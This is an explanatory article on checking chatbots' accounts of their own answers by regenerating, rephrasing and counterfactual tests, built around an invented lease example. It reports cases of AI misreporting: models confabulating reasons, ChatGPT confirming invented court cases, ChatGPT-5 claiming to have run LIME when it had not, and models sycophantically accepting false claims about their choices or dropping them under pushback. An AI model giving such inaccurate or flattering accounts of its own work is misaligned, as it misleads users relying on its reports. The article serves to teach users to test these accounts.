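# Re-asking and resampling as checks on chatbots' explanations of themselves

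## How a chatbot produces an explanation of its own answer

A chatbot answers typed questions using a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. When a chatbot gets something wrong, people often ask it why. The reply is a self-explanation, an account the model generates on request of why it gave an answer or took an action. These accounts are fluent and usually fit the known facts, but they may have no connection to the cause of the mistake. A false account that fits the known facts and isn't intended to deceive is called a confabulation. Re-asking and resampling are simple ways to test a self-explanation. The user has the model answer again, either from exactly the same starting point or with something changed, and compares the results. This doesn't require access to the inside of the model.

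In an invented example, a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give to leave the flat. The chatbot answers 30 days, but clause 4 of the lease sets 60. When she asks, "Why did you say 30 days?", it replies that it mixed up clause 4 with clause 9, which sets 30 days for the parking space. The lease does contain that clause, so the explanation is plausible. Whether it is true depends on what produced the "30", and judging that requires knowing how the chatbot produced its second reply.

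### From the question to the reply

The chatbot's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes its next reply. In the invented example, the context holds the lease, the tenant's first question, the answer "30 days" and her new question. All of it goes in again because the model keeps no running memory of the conversation. OpenAI's documentation for programmers describes each request for text as independent and stateless, so programmers send the earlier messages along with the new one. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers so that programmers don't have to resend it, but the earlier text still counts as input on every turn and the company bills for it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) pictures a new instance of the model starting at each turn with the written history in front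 of it. The paper therefore urges caution about any report in which a model refers back to an earlier turn, since the instance giving the report may not be the one that did what it describes.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score for that token as the next piece of the text. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out:

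P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next token until the reply is complete.

To see what temperature does, suppose the answer about the lease has reached the words "The notice period is", and only three continuations have any real chance: "60" with a score of 5, "30" with a score of 4 and "90" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. At temperature 0.5, "60" rises to 88 per cent and "30" falls to 12. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 57, 35 and 8 per cent. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring continuation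 approaches 100 per cent, and "temperature 0" is shorthand for always choosing it.

With these numbers and a temperature of 1, the tenant's wrong answer was an unlucky draw, and she would have got the right one about three times in four. With other numbers, "30" could have had the highest score and come out nearly every time. The two cases look the same on her screen, and the text of the conversation does not record the draw.

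Her "why" question starts the same procedure. The model scores tokens and the software draws one, and these steps repeat to build a sentence about mixing up clauses from left to right. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) stresses that this makes outputs path-dependent. Each token constrains the ones after it, so at any temperature above 0 the same question can get inconsistent responses on different occasions. Once the reply contains the words "I mixed up clause 4 with", the sentence needs another clause to finish it, and the lease has a suitable one.

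### Why identical requests can differ at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but some variation remains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the intentional randomness of sampling from an unintentional kind, in which identical requests return slightly different scores. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and how the requests are batched affects rounding in the arithmetic. Horace He argued for this cause in a September 2025 article in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to the passage from it that Willison (2025) quotes, most of the variation comes from moment-to-moment changes in server load, which change the batch size.

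In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in roughly 24 per cent of runs for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 9 per cent for llama3.1-8b, a small Meta model. At temperature 0.7 almost every run gave a new text. These figures count any change of wording, so they overstate how often the substance changes. At temperature 0 the average word overlap between outputs was still 0.89 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.97 for llama3.1-8b, where 1 means the same words. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) also found fairly stable results when it ran GPT-5, which does not let users set a temperature, three times on one task with 43 requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96 per cent, and for 33 of the 43 requirements the number of valid results was the same every time.

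Small shifts in the scores matter most when the model's probability is divided among several tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several processor types, batch sizes and models, and found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. In the invented example, a "30" with a 27 per cent chance lies inside that range. At temperature 0, the answer can change when two numbers are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the scores can put a different one on top. Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its method. A user of a public chatbot should assume that the variation has not been removed.

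### What the explanation can draw on

When the tenant asks her question, the model has the text in its context and the general patterns it learned in training. It may also have its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer, if that text is still available.

Companies differ in whether they let a model see its earlier reasoning, and their practices have changed recently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version that covers GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, describes a conversation in which the input and output carry over from step to step but the software discards the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the newer model by default has the available reasoning from all earlier turns in its context, while earlier models have only the reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar change. Its *Understanding the context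 window* described a system that automatically removed earlier reasoning. Under the scheme in its *Thinking*, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning travels with the conversation, and the server decrypts it for the model. The user never sees the full reasoning. Depending on a setting, she gets either a summary written by a different model or nothing, and several recent Claude models may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the reply. All these documents address programmers, and a consumer app can handle its history differently.

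So the invented chatbot may draw on different material to answer the same "why" question. If its reasoning is still in the context and contains the line "clause 9: 30 days", its explanation can repeat something that came before the answer. If the reasoning is gone, the chatbot has to base its explanation on the lease and the words "30 days". The tenant usually cannot tell which is the case.

Even when a chain of thought is still available, it is not a record of what caused the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the question. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. An ordinary chatbot also keeps no record, as it forms its answer, of which passage of the lease raised the score of "30" or by how much.

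An example in OpenAI's documentation shows what this lack does and does not prevent. A program requests a joke and then, in a second request, an explanation of why the joke is funny. OpenAI remarks that the model has all the context it needs for a good response, which is right because what makes a joke funny is in the joke. The text of the joke would not have been enough if the second request had been for the reason the model told that joke and not another. "Why is the notice period 60 days?" is like the request to explain the joke, while "Why did you say 30 days?" is like the request to explain the choice of joke.

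### Can the explanation report the cause?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a chatbot cannot explain how it produced an output. In Sarkar's account, when a user asks for an explanation, the model simply runs again, predicting one token after another to satisfy the new request. A real explanation of the mechanism would refer to things such as the training data, the model's parameters or the activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) that took part in producing the output. If the model cannot draw on this information when it generates the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in one message does not help, because the two may influence each other but the explanation is still not based on the mechanism. He contrasts chatbots' explanations with tools such as LIME and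 SHAP, which calculate from a model's actual behaviour how much each part of an input contributed to an output. He proposes calling chatbots' explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain.

A simpler version of the argument, without the theory, is that a person can usually recall some of what she was thinking a minute ago, but a chatbot keeps only what it wrote. On this view, because its training text is full of people justifying themselves, it produces the sort of justification a person would give, and any match with the computation behind its answer is a coincidence.

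The usual objection is that this misdescribes how chatbots work. Chatbots run on transformers, a type of network that, for each new token, either recomputes its processing of the earlier text or reuses stored results of that processing. The text determines those results, apart from small rounding differences. So as long as the context before the "30" is unchanged, the intermediate results that led to the "30" are available again while the model writes its explanation, and there is as much continuity between one reply and the next as between one word and the next. If so, the model has access to some information about the process, contrary to the condition on which Sarkar's conclusion depends.

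Several things limit how much the reply reveals about the original computation. *information flow in transformers* explains that only some later operations can access a value the network has computed. The last stages of the computation, which settle the next word, are the hardest to recover, because the network would have to redo that work early enough in processing a later word to use the result. If the software has dropped the reasoning or trimmed old messages, the model recomputes its processing of "30" from a different text than the one that produced it. The random draw is not part of the network's computation. Even accessible information may not appear in the reply, since nothing obvious in training favours an accurate account of the model's own processing over one that sounds human.

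"Coincidence" is therefore too strong a word, but it would also be too strong to say with confidence that the model can look back and report how it reached its answer. Experiments on whether models have better access to their own states than an outside reader does have given mixed results, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models can detect changes researchers made to the stored processing of earlier text, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such abilities "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

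### Faithful and plausible

The tenant, though, wants to know whether clause 9 caused the wrong answer, and has no interest in activations. Sarkar himself observes that people rarely explain their actions in terms of neurology, and that their explanations still work well enough. At that everyday level, a self-explanation can be right even if the model has no inside information, because it may be a good guess that a careful stranger could also make from the lease and the wrong answer.

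Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful. They attribute this plausibility partly to developers optimising models for coherent and helpful replies, and partly to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They also warn that an explanation's plausibility can hide its unfaithfulness, and cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

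In the invented example, the explanation about clause 9 is plausible, but it is faithful only if clause 9 helped produce the "30". The model may instead have written "30 days" because the phrase is common in the leases it learned from. In that case, an explanation that said so would be faithful, but it would sound like an excuse to many tenants.

### What happened, why, and what the system can do

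A single reply often contains claims that need different checks. Suppose the invented chatbot had written, "I read the whole lease, but I mixed up clause 4 with clause 9. I can't reliably tell similar clauses apart in long documents." The claim that it read the whole lease is about what happened, the claim that the mix-up led to the "30" is about why, and the last sentence is about what the system can do.

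Checking a chatbot's claim about what happened requires a record from outside its reply, such as the text of the conversation, the document itself or the software's logs. *beyond bullshit* quotes a conversation with Microsoft Copilot in which the user's first message complains that a wrong answer "the other day" cost $130. Copilot had no such conversation in its context, but it replied that it was really sorry. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* tries the same with a start-up that hired a giraffe as its chief executive, supposedly on ChatGPT's advice. Sarkar recounts how New York lawyers filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT, which confirmed that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Searching those databases would have shown that the cases were not there.

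A claim about what a chatbot can do needs to be tested, preferably several times, or checked against the maker's documentation. The chatbot's own estimate is weak evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study of how well chatbots judge their own performance and cautions that they cannot always gauge their confidence accurately. The tenant could paste in a few other leases with similar clauses and count the errors.

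Claims about why something happened are hard to check because no document contains the answer. They are also easy to confuse with claims that can be looked up. The tenant can look up clause 9 and find that it does set 30 days for the parking space, but this shows only that anyone with the lease could have given the same explanation. To learn whether clause 9 affected the answer, she has to run the model again. The four common ways of doing this differ in what they hold fixed.

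| Check | What stays fixed | What changes | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | The whole context, word for word | Only chance and small variations on the server | Have the model answer "Why did you say 30 days?" again |
| Rephrase | The information the user asks for and the earlier conversation | The wording of the question | Ask "What led to the figure of 30?" |
| Fresh session | Only what the user pastes in | The old conversation is gone | Paste the lease into a new conversation and ask about the notice period |
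| Counterfactual test | The task and everything else in the context | The supposed cause | Delete clause 9, or change its 30 days to 45, and ask about the notice period again |

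## Regenerating the explanation in the same conversation

Regenerating the explanation takes less effort than the other checks because most chat apps have a button for it. According to *Response regeneration*, Cloudscape's guidance for chat software designers, the model generates a new response from the same prompt and conversation, and the new response replaces the old one.

### The procedure

In the invented example, the tenant has just read the chatbot's explanation that it mixed up clause 4 with clause 9. She copies the explanation word for word into a separate document. Then she presses the retry button, copies the new version below the old one, and repeats this until she has, say, ten new versions. She sends no messages between retries and does not edit her question.

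She makes copies because apps do not reliably keep the old versions. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, ZhurinovBeket complained that each retry now permanently erased the previous answer. In *Urgent regression*, a forum user reported that the arrows for moving between versions could disappear when the page reloaded, sometimes only after several reloads.

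It is also safer to regenerate before asking anything else. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a user complains that they could no longer retry earlier replies after sending a new message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, however, says that users can retry any response in a conversation. It also describes a "Branch in a new chat" command, which opens a new chat that continues from a chosen reply, so the tenant can experiment there without changing the original.

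A reply to ZhurinovBeket suggested sending the word "regenerate" as a new message, which keeps the earlier version on the screen. This works well for choosing between drafts but fails as a test of an explanation, because the context then holds the first explanation and a request for another, and the model might write the second one to match the first or to differ from it. Asking "Are you sure?" has the same defect. Some retry menus cause a similar problem. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu that offers "Add Details" and "More Concise" beside "Try Again". The software passes the first two choices to the model as feedback, so only the plain retry leaves the context unchanged.

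### What a retry can change unnoticed

A plain retry repeats the text but not always the model or its settings. Sometimes the user changes these on purpose. GitHub (2025) added an option to its programming assistant Copilot to regenerate a response with a different model while keeping the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a user of its app can switch the model or the amount of reasoning at any point, and the change applies from the next response. If the tenant raised the effort level after reading the first explanation, her retries would presumably run at the higher level.

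The model or the way it answers can also change without the user doing anything. In the GPT-5.5 version of ChatGPT, the default setting could switch automatically to longer reasoning before answering, and subscribers on two of the paid plans who reached their message limit were moved to a smaller model until the limit reset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may continue with another available model when a user runs out of allowance for longer reasoning. OpenAI now says that the fast setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switches to longer reasoning for complex requests, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety. When OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, existing chats moved to newer models, so a user who asks about an old mistake may be asking a model that did not make it.

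Users do not always learn which model answered. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, forum users reported getting an older model than the one they had selected. One of them concluded that the fault was over from the model name on the retry button. These complaints are unconfirmed, but a simple precaution would be to write the displayed model name beside each copied version and set aside any version from another model. The tenant should also do all the retries in one sitting and leave her personalisation settings alone, since OpenAI applies changes to them immediately, even in ongoing chats.

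### Regenerating the explanation or the answer

The conversation about the lease contains two replies that the tenant could regenerate, the answer "30 days" and the explanation that followed it. They measure different things. Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, a paper on teaching physics students how language models work, writes a reply as a random draw:

a ~ P(a | H, q, T)

Here, a is the reply, H is the conversation so far, q is the current question, and T is the temperature. When the tenant regenerates the answer, H contains only the lease, and q is her question about notice. When she regenerates the explanation, H also contains that question and the reply "30 days", and q is "Why did you say 30 days?"

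Regenerating the answer therefore estimates how often the chatbot gets this lease wrong, while regenerating the explanation estimates how it accounts for a "30 days" already in the text. The second estimate would be the same if the "30" had been a one-in-a-hundred slip, if a different model had written it, or if a person had typed it into the record.

The tenant can regenerate the answer without losing the conversation by branching a new chat from the first reply and retrying it there. Suppose she gets "60 days" seven times and "30 days" three times, roughly what the invented probabilities in the previous section would produce. The seven correct answers would not show that the clause 9 explanation was false, because a mix-up that happens three times in ten could still have caused the original error. Nor would ten matching explanations show that the chatbot always misreads the lease.

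### Why differing reasons cannot all be reports

Each time the tenant regenerates the explanation, the model receives the same text and, apart from small rounding differences, computes the same scores for the first word of its explanation. If the model had one stored reason for the "30" and the explanations reported it accurately, every version would give that reason. When the versions give different reasons, the differences come from the software's random draws during writing. If two versions contradict each other, at least one is inaccurate, and possibly both are.

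Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made the same argument in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, using the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A human player would choose an object at the start. On their account, the chatbot instead generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, which narrows the set of possible objects without fixing one. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start.

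Shanahan and his co-authors argued this from how such models work and did not report a trial. Tufino has since built a ten-question version as a web application and run it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instructions told the model that it was thinking of an object but did not name one, and the model gave a short justification with each yes or no. In the one game that Tufino describes in detail, the model had already answered that the object was man-made. Tufino then asked whether it was relatively small, sixteen times from that same point in the conversation. The model answered yes fourteen times and no twice. In one justification the object was "compact enough to be carried", and in another it was typically too large. The game that continued from "yes" ended at a lamp, and the one that continued from "no" ended at a car.

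Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the idea with more control. He begins with a thought experiment in which someone plays a secret-number game many times at temperature 0 and raises the temperature only for the last reply, so every game is identical up to that reply. If some games then end with "7" and others with "3", no game can have contained a secret 7 that the others lacked.

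Shkolnikov ran the experiment on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose published parameters let a researcher read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from samples. He gave each model ten options, numbered 0 to 9, with the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." His software wrote the "DONE" itself, along with the answers to several yes-or-no questions that followed, so that the transcript was the same in every run. When he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

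In a control condition, an extra sentence in the instructions set the secret choice at option 8. The models assigned about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability to 8. When asked instead for the two-digit value beside the chosen option, both models gave the right value in all 160 cases. This control rules out a simpler explanation of the first result, that the models were just bad at keeping a secret over several turns, because they kept one reliably when the text contained it.

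In a third condition, Shkolnikov sampled an option from the model and added it to the conversation. The model's preference then matched the sampled option in about 99 per cent of cases. He next asked the model why it had chosen that option, and required the reply to begin "I chose index N because", with the number filled in. The explanations also followed the sampled option, although nothing in the model had distinguished it as the model's choice before sampling. He gives no separate percentage for the explanations, and he scored only the number they named, not the quality of their reasons.

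In another control, Shkolnikov told the model that it had chosen 8 because 8 was an even-numbered option. When asked why it had chosen 8, the model repeated that reason. Shkolnikov had made up the reason, so the repetition shows only that the reason was in the context, not what caused the choice. Similarly, if the tenant's chatbot still has its earlier reasoning in the context, including the line "clause 9: 30 days", ten regenerated explanations could all repeat that line, and their agreement would show only that the line was there.

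The results come from a single-author preprint about a guessing game, and the two models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. They apply only partly to the lease. In the game, there was no choice to report after "DONE", but some computation did produce the "30", so the tenant's question has a true answer even if the chatbot cannot give it. In both cases, though, a model can supply a fitting reason for a recorded answer when no reason came before it, and the reader cannot tell from the reply that this has happened.

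In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues noted an exception that was then mostly hypothetical. A chatbot could write the object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Many current chatbots write such reasoning, and some receive it again on later turns. One that does could really settle on an object at the start of the game, and regenerating its last reply would then give the same object each time.

### When the answer itself was nearly a coin flip

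A chatbot that gives different reasons on different tries may not be making them up, since its answer may have had several causes. Clause 9 could have raised the score of "30", and so could the many leases in the training text with a 30-day notice period. If the chatbot mentioned clause 9 on one try and the usual period on the next, each explanation might be partly right.

Chance can also produce a false answer. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models read a twenty-line equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. He measured which answer the model preferred before the software drew one. Sometimes the model ranked the true answer higher but the software drew the false one. This depended heavily on the sampling settings, which often excluded the less likely answer. The false answer remained possible in 123 of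 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one in five sampled replies was false.

A complete explanation of this kind of wrong answer would have to include the random draw, in which the model gave "60" a higher probability but the software happened to pick "30". An explanation based only on confused clauses leaves that out, even if clause 9 is the reason "30" had any chance at all. The tenant can find out whether chance played a large part only by regenerating the original answer. If "30" comes back almost every time, chance is not the main cause, and she has reason to look for one in the lease or in the wording of her question.

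Answers to "why" questions of any kind also vary somewhat. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, gave the DeepSeek chatbot the same research paper and the same 44 questions eight times from an identical starting point. They scored how similar the eight answers to each question were, with 1 as the closest match. The 23 descriptive questions, such as which data the study used, averaged 0.750, while the 13 questions that asked for a reason averaged 0.551.

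Those questions were about choices made in the paper, not the chatbot's behaviour, so the reason was sometimes in the text. The gap suggests that the tenant should expect her explanations to vary somewhat more than answers to a question like "What does clause 4 say?" Siebers and Frantz also caution that their measure captures overlap in topic, so a low score does not necessarily mean disagreement. Two explanations that blame clause 9 in different words agree on the cause, which is what matters here, so the tenant should sort her copies by the cause they name.

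Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that, because the same input can produce different answers and self-explanations, researchers should not treat the output of a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful. A single run is not definitive evidence that an explanation is unfaithful either, since one odd explanation among ten consistent ones may be due to chance.

### How people take conflicting versions

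Tufino reports that practising teachers in workshops saw the game branch from the same history to different objects, and many then asked how the model picks its object at the beginning. Tufino reads this question as a sign that they still believed the model keeps a hidden object in memory. Students asked why, if the model draws its answers at random, it keeps getting standard physics exercises right. Tufino answers that the model samples the same way in both cases, but a well-defined problem leaves very few likely continuations, while "I am thinking of an object" leaves many.

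These are impressions from preliminary workshops. Tufino reports no counts, comparison group or test of what participants believed afterwards, so his claim that the activity leads learners to give up the idea of a stored answer is untested. The teachers' question is still useful, because the tenant is likely to ask a version of it when she sees that her ten explanations disagree. Asking which one is the real reason assumes that one of them must be.

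According to the complaint, ZhurinovBeket had relied on the button to produce several variants and choose the best. This is a sensible way to pick a draft of a letter, but applied to explanations, it selects for plausibility. A user who regenerates until a reason sounds right ends up with the most convincing account, which may still be unfaithful, and more retries will make the chosen account sound better. Users can avoid this by deciding in advance how many versions to collect and keeping all of them, including the silly ones.

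### Ten regenerations of the lease explanation

Suppose the tenant in the invented example regenerates the explanation ten times. In six versions, the chatbot blames a mix-up with clause 9. In three, it says it fell back on 30 days because that is the usual notice period for a flat. In one, it says the document was cut off before the relevant clause.

The ten versions cannot all be accurate reports of a single stored reason, but some of them are compatible. Clause 9 and the usual period could both have pushed the chatbot towards "30". The cut-off story fits with clause 9 only if the app dropped a passage from the middle of the text. Clause 9 comes after clause 4, so if the text had ended before clause 4, the chatbot would not have received clause 9 and could not have confused the two.

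The cut-off explanation is also a claim about what happened, so the tenant can check it without relying on the chatbot. Apps limit how much text a model receives. OpenAI, for example, listed a limit of 16,000 tokens, or very roughly 12,000 English words, for free users of its fast GPT-5.5 setting. An ordinary lease is much shorter. If hers is too, and all of it appears in the message she sent, she can reject the explanation.

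Six of the remaining nine versions attribute the "30" to clause 9, and three do not. This split estimates how often this chatbot, given this conversation, will give clause 9 as the cause, not how likely it is that clause 9 was responsible. Clause 9 contains the only other notice period in the lease, that period is also 30, and mixing up two clauses is a familiar human error. A model would therefore be likely to give that explanation even if clause 9 had contributed nothing to the "30".

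In the ten earlier retries of the original answer, the chatbot gave the correct 60 days seven times, so the "30" was partly chance, which none of the ten explanations mentions. The rest could be due to the parking clause or to how common 30-day terms are in leases, and regenerating the explanation more times would not decide between them. That would require changing the lease, for example by deleting clause 9 and checking whether "30" still appears in about three of ten answers.

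## Rephrasing the question and pushing back

All ten explanations in the previous section were answers to the same question, "Why did you say 30 days?" A question's assumptions may shape the answer, so rephrasing the question tests how far the explanation depends on it. The user keeps the earlier conversation fixed and changes only how she asks.

### Five questions from one saved point

In the invented example, the tenant goes back to the point just after the chatbot answered "30 days" and asks five questions, each in its own branch so that earlier explanations aren't in the context of later replies. She also asks every question several times, since two replies to the same wording can differ by chance.

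| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Why did you say 30 days?" | Open question, the starting point for comparison |
| "What led to the figure of 30?" | Neutral rewording |
| "How did you arrive at 30 days?" | Neutral rewording |
| "Did you say 30 because that is the usual notice period for a flat?" | Suggests a different cause from the one the chatbot gave |
| "Did you run out of space before you reached clause 4?" | Suggests a cause that she knows to be false |

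Neutral wordings are harder to write than they look. "Which clause did you take the 30 from?" implies that the figure came from a clause, which leaves out the possibility that the chatbot gave 30 because it is the usual notice period. "Why did you get the notice period wrong?" implies that the answer was wrong, so the chatbot will probably accept that it made a mistake and give a cause for it.

All five branches start after the "30" is in the conversation, so nothing the tenant types in them can change what produced it. If the stated cause shifts more between neutral wordings than between retries of one wording, the wording is affecting the explanation. If the stated cause stays the same across wordings, the explanation does not depend on those words, but it can still be false, since clause 9 is the obvious thing to blame under almost any wording.

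A "yes" to the question about the usual notice period does not contradict the earlier explanation, since both causes may have played a part. But if the chatbot now names only the usual period and drops clause 9, it has changed its explanation to match the suggestion.

The tenant can use the question about space to judge how much to trust such a "yes". If the chatbot confirms a cause that cannot have operated, she should give little weight to a "yes" about any other cause. A "no" is less informative, because the chatbot may have been able to check the suggestion against the text. If she had asked whether it took the 30 from clause 40, in a lease with twenty clauses, it could have said no after rereading the lease. That would not show how it handles a suggestion it cannot look up, such as one about what influenced the "30". The false cause should therefore be about as hard to look up as the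 real candidates. Running out of space qualifies, because the lease does not mention the app's size limit.

### How far explanations move with the prompt

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much self-explanations change with the prompt. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets at temperature 0. For each pair of records, such as two shop listings for a camera, the model decided whether both described the same thing and scored how much each field, such as the camera's model name or sensor, had contributed to its decision. One prompt only described the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third added ten worked examples.

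The researchers then compared how a model ranked the fields under different prompts, using a measure called Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, it is:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of fields that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A record with four fields has six pairs, so two rankings that agree on four pairs and disagree on two have a tau of 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The values for Claude and Llama were often between 0 and 0.5, while ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6.

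These figures overstate the effect of wording alone, because asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding examples also changes the task. The models also gave the decision and the explanation in the same reply, so each prompt may have changed how the model decided, and two different rankings could each be accurate for the run that produced it. The tenant avoids this problem by branching after the answer.

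Teofili and colleagues also tested whether the rankings were faithful by removing the highest-scored fields first and measuring how fast the model's accuracy fell. Rewording the prompt changed Claude's rankings considerably but made little difference to their faithfulness on this test.

In a further experiment, they asked each model to describe in precise, formula-level terms how it had calculated its scores, and collected twenty replies per model. ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME and gave the equations. LIME queries a model many times with altered inputs, which had not happened here, and in several replies ChatGPT-5 called its values "illustrative placeholders". The method Llama described changed from record to record, from word similarity to differences between values to overlap in word frequency. Claude described the same rule of thumb throughout and added that it had not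 run LIME.

Asking for a formula may itself have been leading, since it presupposes that the model used one. Claude's answer was more cautious, and the researchers call it the most transparent of the three. But they had no independent record of how Claude arrived at its scores, so its steady answer may or may not be accurate.

### When other text suggests the reply

Suggestive wording can also affect a self-report when it appears elsewhere in the context. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models worked as agents, calling software tools in a loop. They had to submit data until a system accepted it, but the system rejected every submission and gave a new requirement each time. With every tool call, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

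In the main condition, the models could also call a tool that supposedly reset their processing to baseline when they noticed strain. The tool had no effect on the task, and no run succeeded. After a model used it, its next rating was on average 1.17 points lower. The drop was between 1.38 and 1.52 points for three of the models and 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low.

A model might call the relief tool when its rating is at a peak, and the rating would then probably fall anyway. Szeider therefore ran a control with a neutral tool that checked the system's status. In every model, ratings fell less after this tool (by 0 to 0.57 points) than after the relief tool. In another version, the relief tool kept its soothing description but returned a neutral message. Ratings fell as much as before (1.29 points), so the description alone was enough to produce the drop.

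In a follow-up, Szeider told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool, and the size of the drops was not reliably different from before. Claude Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. The evidence that an instruction does not remove the effect therefore comes from two of the four models.

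The model was rating a state, not giving reasons for an answer, so the result applies to the lease only by analogy. Szeider draws a comparison with personality questionnaires, on which models' scores also depend heavily on the prompt. The ratings may even have been accurate, since the description may have changed the model's processing, much as a sugar pill can reduce pain, and the ratings may have reflected that change. This defence doesn't work for an explanation of the "30", because the tenant's wording came after the "30" and could not have influenced it.

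### Telling a model what it chose

A leading question contains a claim about what the model did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied such claims with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and watches whether the person notices. Fifteen models each picked the better chatbot response in 200 pairs and gave reasons. Wu then told the model that it had made the opposite choice. A model that had picked Response B would read, "Great, so you preferred Response A", followed by a request to explain what made A stronger.

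Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. In one example from a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 picked B because B tried to steer the conversation towards practical steps, and called A unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told it that it had chosen A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for an unnecessary tangent.

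The rates were low partly because the models could reread their original reasons and compare them with the false claim. Wu repeated the test with models that had given only the letter of their choice and no reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. It fell in one model, and six caught nearly every false claim in both versions. The letter was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 had evidence against the false claims it accepted. Wu also gave 50 people a similar task, and they did worse, missing 91 per cent of the swaps.

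The invented chatbot answered only "30 days", which resembles the version without reasons. If its reasoning had stayed in the context and contained the line "clause 9: 30 days", it could have used that line to counter the suggestion that it ran out of space.

In a separate condition, Wu credited the model with its real choice and then disagreed, saying the other response was much better and "I think you should reconsider." Across thirteen models, the median rate of accepting this objection was 91.4 per cent. Wu left out the other two models because a coding error had mixed a false claim into the objection. Many models that corrected a false statement about their choice thus abandoned the choice itself when the user objected. Some of these reversals may have been reasonable, since which response is better is partly a matter of taste, and the measure does not separate sensible reconsideration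 from giving in. None of the fifteen is a current flagship model, so the exact rates may have changed.

A user can test for simple agreement by asking a yes-or-no question both ways round. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these questions. They measured the bias towards "yes" as:

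β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1

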